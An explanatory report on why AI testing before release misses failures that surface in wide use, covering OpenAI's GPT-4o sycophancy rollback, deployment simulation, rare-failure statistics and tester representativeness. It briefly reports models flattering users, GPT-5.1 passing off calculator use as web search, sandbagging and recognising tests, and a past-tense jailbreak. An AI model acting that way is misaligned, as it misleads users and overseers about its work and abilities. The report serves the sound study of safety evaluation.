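# Why testing before release missed AI failures that appeared in wide use

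## How AI models are tested before release

Pre-release evaluation is the testing a developer does on an AI model, or on a product built around one, before the public can use it. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it with extra safeguards. The next step is deployment, which means making the model available for real work, to the public or to a company's own staff.

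Some failures have come to light only after release, even though some form of testing had come first in each case. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model flattered users. Users of Anthropic's Claude models have noticed drops in quality after release, and agents (models that act through tools over many steps, such as by running commands or editing files) have damaged real computer systems.

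### What a test of a language model measures

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The context consists of the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, any memories the product has stored about the user, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages. A change in any of these can change the answer. Even when the context stays the same, the random choice of pieces can lead to a good answer one time and a bad one another time.

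The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists inconsistent answers to identical inputs among the limitations of current systems. It also notes that adding irrelevant information to maths problems can significantly reduce accuracy.

One good answer therefore proves little. Testers can instead estimate a failure rate, the share of responses, conversations or users in which a given failure occurs. The rate depends on which unit they count. If one response in 1,000 is bad, and bad responses occur independently, then about one in 50 conversations of twenty responses will contain at least one. A grader decides which responses count as bad. The grader may be a person but is often another model, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of conversations. Testers often hold the earlier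 part of a conversation, called the conversation prefix, fixed and examine only the response that follows.

### The steps at OpenAI in May 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew the GPT-4o update, describes its release process in detail. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. At the time, OpenAI often tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one candidate model, and put the candidate through a series of checks.

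Offline evaluations run a fixed set of prompts through the model and score the answers, with no live users involved. OpenAI used them to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Developers can repeat these evaluations exactly to compare one version with the next, but they cover only the situations someone included in the set. OpenAI did not say that a poor score would block a launch.

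OpenAI's own experts also spent a good deal of time talking to each new model, in spot checks the company called "vibe checks". The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. They judged whether the model felt helpful and respectful in practice, to catch what automated tests and user statistics might miss. The people deciding on the launch could set aside their findings.

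Safety evaluations were the only checks that OpenAI explicitly said could block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception too, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. So in the spring of 2025, OpenAI had a formal standard for blocking a model that would help an attacker, but no equally firm standard for one that misled an ordinary user.

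Under the same heading, OpenAI listed two checks for its most advanced models. The first tested whether a model could cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The second was red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI also applied red teaming to models that introduced risky new product features, but not necessarily to routine updates of existing models. A red team can adapt its attacks to the system being tested, unlike a fixed set of questions. However, the results are hard to reproduce, and finding no problems does not show that the risk is low. Bengio and colleagues point out that results vary with who is on the team, what instructions the testers receive, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has.

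The last step was a small A/B test, in which the developer gives the new version to a random share of users and compares their behaviour and ratings with those of everyone else. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. This is a borderline case of pre-release evaluation, because the users in the test already have the model. OpenAI ran the test only after the safety checks and named no result that would automatically stop a launch. A favourable result contributed to its decision to launch the April update.

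OpenAI then promised to start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement, and even if the A/B test looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the process and would run an extra trial phase with volunteers for some launches.

### What had changed by 2026

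By June 2026 OpenAI had added deployment simulation to the targeted evaluations, red teaming and other checks in its safety review, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In deployment simulation, the company takes recent conversations and tasks from real users of a released model, removes that model's last answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. Graders then look for failures, and the company uses the share of answers that fail to forecast the failure rate after release.

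The method draws its test contexts from what users have already typed, so testers don't have to imagine what users might type. OpenAI was still using its older tests, a set of deliberately challenging prompts, for launch decisions and for system cards, the safety documents that accompany big releases. The company said that simulation results had informed some deployment decisions and that it expected the method to play a larger part. It did not say what forecast rate would lead it to refuse to release a model.

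Testing agents takes more care, because an agent that acts on live systems during a test can do damage. Testers commonly run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything real. OpenAI also used a second model to imitate the tools' replies, so that the agent under test never touched a live system.

Bengio and colleagues single out Anthropic's use of threat modelling, which comes before any test is run. Threat modelling is a structured attempt to work out how someone could misuse a model or how harm could come about. Anthropic includes it in its ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a set of requirements for releasing models with more dangerous capabilities. Twelve companies published or updated documents setting out such rules in 2025, usually requiring certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability.

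A bad or unclear result under these rules does not have to stop a release. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons, and released their models with additional safeguards. It was up to the developers to judge whether this was acceptable. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating such a judgement before release.

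### Three ways a failure gets through

A failure can get past all these steps because no test created the conditions for it. "Calculator hacking" is probably an example. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web-browsing tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. OpenAI concluded in hindsight that replaying real conversations would have revealed the behaviour before release. It explained that realistic contexts can bring out behaviour that narrower test sets never do, but it did not say exactly which of its earlier tests had missed the problem or why.

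In other cases, the failure occurs during testing but the measurements do not detect it. Users in the A/B test of OpenAI's April 2025 update talked to the sycophantic model, and the results seemed to show that they liked it. OpenAI later acknowledged that the test lacked the signals needed to reveal sycophancy in enough detail. Adding more users would not have helped much, because they would have given the same kind of rating.

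Finally, a company may release a model even after someone notices the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company launched it because its other results were good. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the biggest miss appeared to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the judgment of people who had used the model. That seems right but incomplete, because the testers' warning was vague. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. A clearer measurement would have made their warning harder to dismiss.

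As the GPT-4o case shows, one failure can get through testing in more than one way, and each way needs a different remedy. If the tests did not include the conditions that produce the failure, the developer needs other prompts, other testers, longer conversations or simply more of them. If the measurement could not detect the failure, the developer needs a better grader or a different statistic. If a warning was overruled, the remedy lies in who decides and by what rule, and more testing will not fix it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026), the research paper behind OpenAI's new method, divides the technical part of the problem similarly. A developer has to simulate enough conversations, and then needs an auditing method sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them.

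### The evaluation gap

Performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Tests can understate a system's dangers or overstate its usefulness. In one study they cite, an AI agent produced working code, but people had to put significant effort into documentation, formatting and quality before a project could use it.

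One problem is that many benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. A model can often find the right option in a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and it may have memorised the answers if the questions were in its training data. In experiments, models have also performed worse under test than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can also recognise that they are probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that this became more common during 2025. If a model has recognised a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave with users.

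No set of tests can anticipate every failure, because people use models in so many different ways. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A tester who writes every request in the present tense would miss this weakness.

Bengio and colleagues also claim that even good benchmark scores do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and they describe two studies in some detail. Neither study quite shows what a reader might take from the summary.

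In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The training data was 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, with the models' replies rewritten in a warmer tone but with the same content. On factual and medical questions, the warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. The increase given in the abstract is 10 to 30 points, the range that Bengio and colleagues repeat. Two models trained in the same way on cold, direct replies did about as well as their originals or better, so the warmth seems to be responsible, not the retraining itself. But on two popular benchmarks, of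 general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about the same as before, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

Bengio and colleagues infer from this experiment that some harms surface only during deployment, which is a stronger conclusion than it supports. Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors without deploying a model, by adding a sentence or two to existing test questions. Errors rose on four established question sets even without the additions. A developer who looked only at the two general benchmarks would have missed the problem, but any developer could run the better test before release.

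Bengio and colleagues describe clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 "real interactions", from models with strong benchmark scores. Bhimani (2025), the chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, reports in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* that these were 307,038 calls with the company's healthcare agent, which 6,234 licensed US clinicians evaluated in a safety-validation programme. Bhimani does not say that patients made the calls. By the company's own figures, the share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 99.38% over four versions of the agent. If accurate, these figures are evidence for very thorough testing with expert graders, but little evidence of what only the public can find.

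Better internal testing can catch some of the failures that now appear only after release, but others need real use to reveal them. A reasonable test is whether the developer, with what it had before release, could have created the conditions for the failure, recognised it and acted on it. If so, more or better testing is the answer. Real use is needed when the information does not exist yet, such as how people will change their habits once a product can do something new. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI observed that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

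What testing can catch before release also changes, because developers can use today's production traffic to test the next model. For failures that testing still misses, developers can use a staged release, widening access step by step with a check before each step. Afterwards, they can watch for drift, a change over time in how the released product behaves, whatever its cause.

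## How many test conversations it takes to find a rare failure

Testers can miss a failure simply because they ran too few conversations. The number they need depends mainly on the failure rate.

Let p be the share of conversations in which the failure occurs. A randomly chosen conversation has a 1 − p chance of not containing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them miss the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. If testers expect three failures, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. So they need about 3/p conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

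A suite of 10,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations. Testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding it. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily. After n tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean run of 10,000 conversations is therefore compatible with 30,000 cases a day in that product.

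Some serious failures are this rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the rates at which OpenAI's graders found 20 kinds of failure in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 after release. The graders looked at one response per conversation. The table shows four of those rates, and the last two columns follow from the formula above.

| Failure | Cases per 100,000 responses | Responses needed for a 95% chance of one case | Chance that 10,000 responses contain none |
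|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting something as fact when the model's own reasoning indicates otherwise | 322.3 | about 930 | practically zero |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | about 8,500 | 3% |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | about 58,000 | 59% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | about 81,000 | 69% |

A random sample of 10,000 responses would almost certainly include the first two failures, but would more likely than not miss each of the other two, which can do far more harm to the person affected.

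All this assumes that the grader recognises every case. If it recognises only half, it reports the failure at a rate of p/2, and the testers need twice as many conversations, or 600,000 in the example. False alarms also add work. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms in 300,000 conversations, and someone would have to separate them from the roughly three real cases.

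Finding a failure is also much easier than measuring its rate. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations, so the lowest rate they could estimate was 0.001%, or one case. They noted that a failure would need a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, as the rule of three predicts. But one case in 100,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. To measure a rate to within about 10%, testers need around 100 cases, which would take about ten million conversations for a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

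### OpenAI's threshold for a new failure

OpenAI used a more demanding calculation than the rule of three for GPT-5.4. Before looking at data from after the release, it recorded a prediction and the method for checking it. The prediction was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a detectable rate, which OpenAI set at 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. The sample was about 700,000 real conversations. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.0004%, or about 1 in 233,000. OpenAI's threshold was nearly seven times as high.

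Most of the difference comes from OpenAI's requirement that a new failure appear at least ten times. This is sensible because an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for could easily dismiss one odd answer. A 95% chance of at least ten cases requires an expected number of about 16 instead of three. OpenAI also allowed for up to ten different new failures and accepted a 5% total risk of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. This raises the expected number to 20, and 20 divided by 700,000 is 0.00286%.

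The audit found no new kind of failure. This supports the prediction only if the audit catches every failure that appears ten times or more, as OpenAI assumed. OpenAI's evidence for that assumption is a single success in hindsight, with calculator hacking, a fairly common failure. Even if the assumption holds, a failure just below the threshold would occur almost 2,900 times in 100 million responses.

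### Failures that cluster

So far p has been an average over all traffic, but some failures occur almost entirely within one group of users or one type of conversation. Suppose a failure occurs only in a group that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and in 1% of that group's conversations. Its overall rate is 1 in 100,000, so testers who sample all traffic at random need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding it. Only about 300 of those come from the group. Testers who sample the group directly need only about 300 conversations for the same chance, and they can still estimate the overall rate by multiplying the rate within the group by the group's share of traffic.

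Sampling by group reduces the number of test conversations needed only if testers choose the right group, which requires knowing who uses the product and how. If testers suspect that the failure could occur in any of several groups, they can sample 300 conversations from each. Even 20 groups would require only 6,000 conversations.

Clustering within a test suite has the opposite effect. Suppose a suite has 10,000 prompts, made by rewording each of 100 scenarios 100 times, and a failure depends only on the scenario and affects one scenario in 1,000. The suite contains only 100 independent tests, so it has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Putting n = 10,000 into the formula would wrongly give a negligible chance.

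### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Sampling heavily from a risky group and then correcting for its small share of traffic is a simple form of importance sampling. In general, testers draw from a source where failures are more common and give each failure a lower weight to compensate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the random choices a model makes when it answers a single prompt.

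Testing only one answer per request can miss many failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the likeliest next piece of text. When the team drew 10,000 random answers to each request from the same model, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

To avoid sampling so many answers, the researchers built an unsafe version of each model. They compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on safe and unsafe examples, and used the difference to push the model towards harmful answers. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and gave each harmful one a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model would give that answer and q(x) is the probability under the unsafe version.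 A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the original and 1 in 100 under the unsafe version gets a weight of one thousandth. The average weight over all sampled answers, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer to that prompt.

The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no failures about 95% of the time. It was also at least as accurate as ordinary sampling in tests of sycophancy and hallucination, which used 20 leading questions each. However, the comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, where testers most need the method. For harmful requests, it used 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which would contain only one failure on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

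The method also requires the model's weights (the numbers that define it), which outside testers of a commercial model usually can't access. It relies on the grader as much as ordinary sampling does. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering. An accurate estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the next. In one case, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst of 25 rewordings.

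Testers therefore also need a way to use the prompts they have tried to estimate the risk from the many more that users will type. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a method based on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. They estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, and keep the ten highest. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest scores tends towards one of three types, and they assume it is the Gumbel type. If so, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value falls roughly in a straight line as that value rises, provided the value is high enough. They fit the line to the ten worst prompts and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. For example, they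 can use a test of 900 prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in 90,000 is to produce the behaviour.

For those two sizes, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value, versus 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

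Most of these forecasts concerned the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce harmful information more often than not. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million conversations would require forecasting five orders of magnitude ahead. They expect the line to continue, but nobody can confirm that without a sample of similar size.

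Both approaches work best when some prompts already have a measurable chance of causing the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a harder case, in which the model makes no random choices and almost every input is harmless. They estimated how often a random input would make a very small model produce one particular piece of text. They chose outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion runs. Each estimation method was allowed the equivalent of only about 65,000 runs.

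One group of methods searched for inputs that made the output more likely, again using importance sampling to correct for the search. A second group recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent. With n records, this gives n² artificial ones, enough to include events far too rare to appear in the original sample. Importance sampling did best, and both groups did better than ordinary sampling. But a search doesn't help if it can't find any input that causes the failure, so Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach.

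Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirmed that this problem matters. For the rarest outputs, the search methods often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. They also showed that the best method depends on which error is worse. Their own method performed best or close to it when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could perform best because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer might reasonably prefer that bias for a catastrophic failure. All of these results come from models with one to four layers, tested on artificial inputs and outputs of a single piece of text, so the conditions were very different from a test of a commercial chatbot.

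*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals. The method breaks one small probability into a chain of larger ones: how often an answer passes a moderate length, how often one of those answers passes a greater length, and so on. Three steps of 10% each give an estimate of 1 in 1,000. However, the researchers generated the prompts from their own mathematical distribution, and they warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A developer could use the results to compare two models under the same conditions, but not to predict the number of cases per day.

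### Contexts missing from the sample

If a failure requires a context that never occurs in the sampled population, the probability p of seeing it in any test conversation is zero. The probability of missing it in all n conversations, (1 − p)ⁿ, is then one, however large n is. Collecting more conversations from the same population makes the testers more confident but no more likely to find the failure.

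Even OpenAI's very large samples leave out some kinds of use. The ChatGPT data in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve models. OpenAI also excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, traffic from software that calls its models directly, and conversations with attached files. A failure that occurs only when the model reads an attached file could not have appeared in this data.

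Tests that use old conversations can also miss failures. Sheahan and Carroll tried to predict the failure rates of recent OpenAI models from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For six kinds of failure that they linked to agents and tool use, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. They suggest that the older, mostly short chats lack the contexts that cause these failures. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the same chats produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate.

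New abilities create contexts that no past conversation contains, and attackers change their prompts after seeing how a model responds. Wu and Hilton suggest designing a distribution that gives every possible input at least a tiny probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe over that distribution. Nobody has yet shown that such estimates are reliable for a full-size model. For now, testers have to work out which contexts are missing and write or collect those conversations.

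## Choosing testers who resemble the users

Some failures occur only with certain kinds of people, and testing will miss them unless those people, or good stand-ins for them, take part. Developers draw testers from several groups. Staff try out each new model, as OpenAI's model designers did in the "vibe checks" before the April 2025 update. Contracted experts, such as doctors, write test questions or judge answers in their own field. Paid raters label large numbers of responses according to written instructions. A company may keep a network of outside specialists for red teaming. Volunteers sign up for early access, which is also a stage of release. Developers can also use simulated users, which are language models told to play a certain kind of person in a conversation with the model under test.

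Staff, red teamers and volunteers all differ from the public. Staff know how a model works and how to phrase a request. Red teamers look for problems, whereas most users who run into them are trying to do something else. Volunteers are often people who like trying new software. How much these differences matter depends on who the users are.

### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and computer programming for only 4.2% of messages. Staff at an AI company probably use a new model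 for programming much more often than the public does, so their everyday use is a poor substitute for the public's.

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. At the June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day, that would be around 50 million a day. Health accounts for over 5% of messages worldwide, according to an OpenAI report cited in The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*.

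The mix of users also changes. In the first months after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, about 80% of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025 the figure was 48%. A panel of volunteers from those first months would therefore have been a poor match for users in 2025. Among adults who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of messages. Use grew disproportionately in countries with an annual income of $10,000 to $40,000 per person. Growth continued across age groups and in more countries in 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

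As AI use grows outside the richest countries, more conversations probably take place in languages that a developer's staff can't read. A test in English doesn't show how the model answers the same question in Bengali or Swahili. Translating the test helps, but the translation keeps the author's assumptions, for example about which crisis line exists or which medicines a pharmacy sells without a prescription. Testers who live where the language is spoken can correct these assumptions.

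A developer could recruit testers to match the published shares and still miss important groups, including minors. The sample that Chatterji and colleagues classified excluded anyone who gave an age under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, users who had opted out of sharing their conversations for training, and business and education accounts.

Minors use chatbots, including for sensitive subjects. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental health advice. OpenAI began rolling out a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Two months later Common Sense Media, a non-profit, reported on tests in which it used more than a dozen teen accounts to discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with ChatGPT. Its testers found that ChatGPT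 often alerted parents late or not at all.

OpenAI disputed the result, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. The company said that linking the parent and teen accounts could take hours, so much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Whichever explanation is right, testers have to match more than a user's age, because a new account with no history may behave differently from one that a teenager has used for months.

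### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of distress. The table gives these estimates and the chance that a group of testers drawn at random from ChatGPT's weekly users would include at least one such person.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Chance of at least one among 100 testers | Chance of at least one among 1,000 testers |
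|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7% | 50% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 14% | 78% |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 14% | 78% |

The formula for missing a rare failure also gives the chance that a set of testers leaves out a rare group of users. For the psychosis or mania group, the chance that 100 testers include at least one member is 1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰, or about 7%. It rises to about half with 1,000 testers and to 95% with about 4,300.

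One such tester wouldn't be enough either. If the model responded harmfully to one in twenty people in the group, the developer would need to test about 60 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful response. Finding 60 by random recruitment would take about 86,000 testers. The developer has to recruit from the group directly or imitate its members, as with other failures that cluster in a small group.

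These small shares amount to large numbers of people. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week and 1.2 million showed suicidal intent. Landymore's *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering* gives 2.4 million for people with suicidal thoughts, which is twice what OpenAI's percentage implies and equals the suicidal and emotionally dependent groups added together. Even for the two groups combined, 2.4 million could be too high, because OpenAI warned that they overlap.

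All three estimates depend heavily on how accurate the detector is. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users would flag about 1,630 people, about 1,000 of them false alarms. The company would then report 0.16% instead of 0.07%. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said its estimates might change materially, but it did not publish its detectors' error rates alongside them.

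The figures count possible signs of illness in what people type during a single week. They don't show how many users are ill or whether ChatGPT contributed to their condition. If different people show signs each week, the share over a year is much higher than 0.07%.

Landymore, citing *Wired*, also criticised OpenAI for relying on its own benchmarks. This criticism applies most strongly to the company's claim that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI defined what counted as an undesired response, trained the model to avoid such responses, and then measured the improvement with its own tools. Mills Rodrigo argues more generally that companies' deliberate secrecy keeps researchers and clinicians from learning how chatbots affect mental health.

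By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users. If 0.07% of them still showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be more than 700,000 people, but OpenAI had warned that its users' behaviour could change. Its later figures mostly describe how its models respond rather than how many users are in distress. For example, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

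### What clinicians add

For the October 2025 update, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal answers, rated or analysed responses, or gave general advice. OpenAI did not say how many did each task or which languages they worked in. It also did not mention any testers who had experienced psychosis or a suicidal crisis.

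Before the update, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm but not emotional dependence or other mental health emergencies. OpenAI created test sets for both with the update, according to an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. It then compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% on psychosis, mania and similar problems, from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence, and from 77% to 91% on self-harm.

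OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the 73% is not the share of distressed users whom the older model failed. The three sets may also differ in difficulty. Still, the August version did best in the one area that OpenAI's standard tests already covered. Clinicians could have helped write the missing tests before August, without any distressed person using the new model.

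Clinicians don't always agree on what a good answer is. In OpenAI's review of more than 1,800 responses, they agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71 and 77% of the time. Two people labelling at random would agree about half the time. A developer therefore needs several clinicians to rate each response, and should be cautious about small differences between models.

Even a large group of experts can produce a test that covers the wrong cases. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) reports that 332 of the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, which OpenAI built with its physician network, are about mental health. Of these, 26.8% concern postpartum depression, 4.5% suicidal crisis and 0.9% (three conversations) psychosis. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations without any visible effect on its overall score. The paper recommends reporting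 results separately for each area.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a newer test meant to cover everyday worries as well as emergencies. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, some with users aged 13 to 17. More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries, who together know 19 languages, helped develop it. Two experts independently wrote the scoring criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them.

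This is a fuller description of the experts than OpenAI gave in 2025. But their knowledge of 19 languages is useful only to the extent that the test conversations use those languages. Emergencies make up 28.3% of the conversations, far more than in real use, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of topics does not match ChatGPT's. This mix is reasonable for testing how well a model handles emergencies, but it means that the average score can't be used to predict the failure rate after release.

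### Raters disagree about what is harmful

The make-up of a pool also affects which responses count as failures. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States, recruited from several age and ethnic groups, to judge the same 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke unsafe answers from a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work. Each of the remaining 104 judged every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "yes" meant that the rater considered the conversation unsafe.

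Google's in-house safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of cases. In 30% of cases the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4% the reverse. A company would therefore get a very different failure rate for the same model depending on whether it used its experts or this crowd. The experts weren't necessarily right. They also wrote the guidelines for raters, so they may have noticed violations that others missed, or applied rules stricter than most people would want. The researchers had also selected conversations so that about half carried an "unsafe" label, so disagreement could be much lower in ordinary use.

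The evidence about age, gender and ethnicity is less clear. Aroyo and colleagues found that these characteristics did not all affect judgements equally. Among ethnic groups, Latino raters agreed most with one another on one measure, and white raters did on two others. Some disagreement probably came from mistakes or unclear questions. But Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work by Goyal and others, who found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments significantly differently from raters in neither group.

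A majority vote can hide such differences. Aroyo and colleagues note that most labelling projects use only three to five raters per conversation. Suppose that 10% of users would find a response harmful, for a reason that the other 90% don't notice. A random panel of five has a 41% chance of including anyone from that minority, but less than a 1% chance of including the three needed for a majority. Adding more random raters makes the majority vote even more likely to miss the problem. Instead, the developer can recruit enough raters from the minority that it can report their judgements separately. It can also record the share of raters who object, and have someone examine any response that a particular group often calls harmful.

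### When ordinary people use a good model badly

Testers can also differ from users in what they know. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). In this University of Oxford study, the researchers preregistered their plan, recording it in advance, and randomly assigned participants to use a language model or join a control group.

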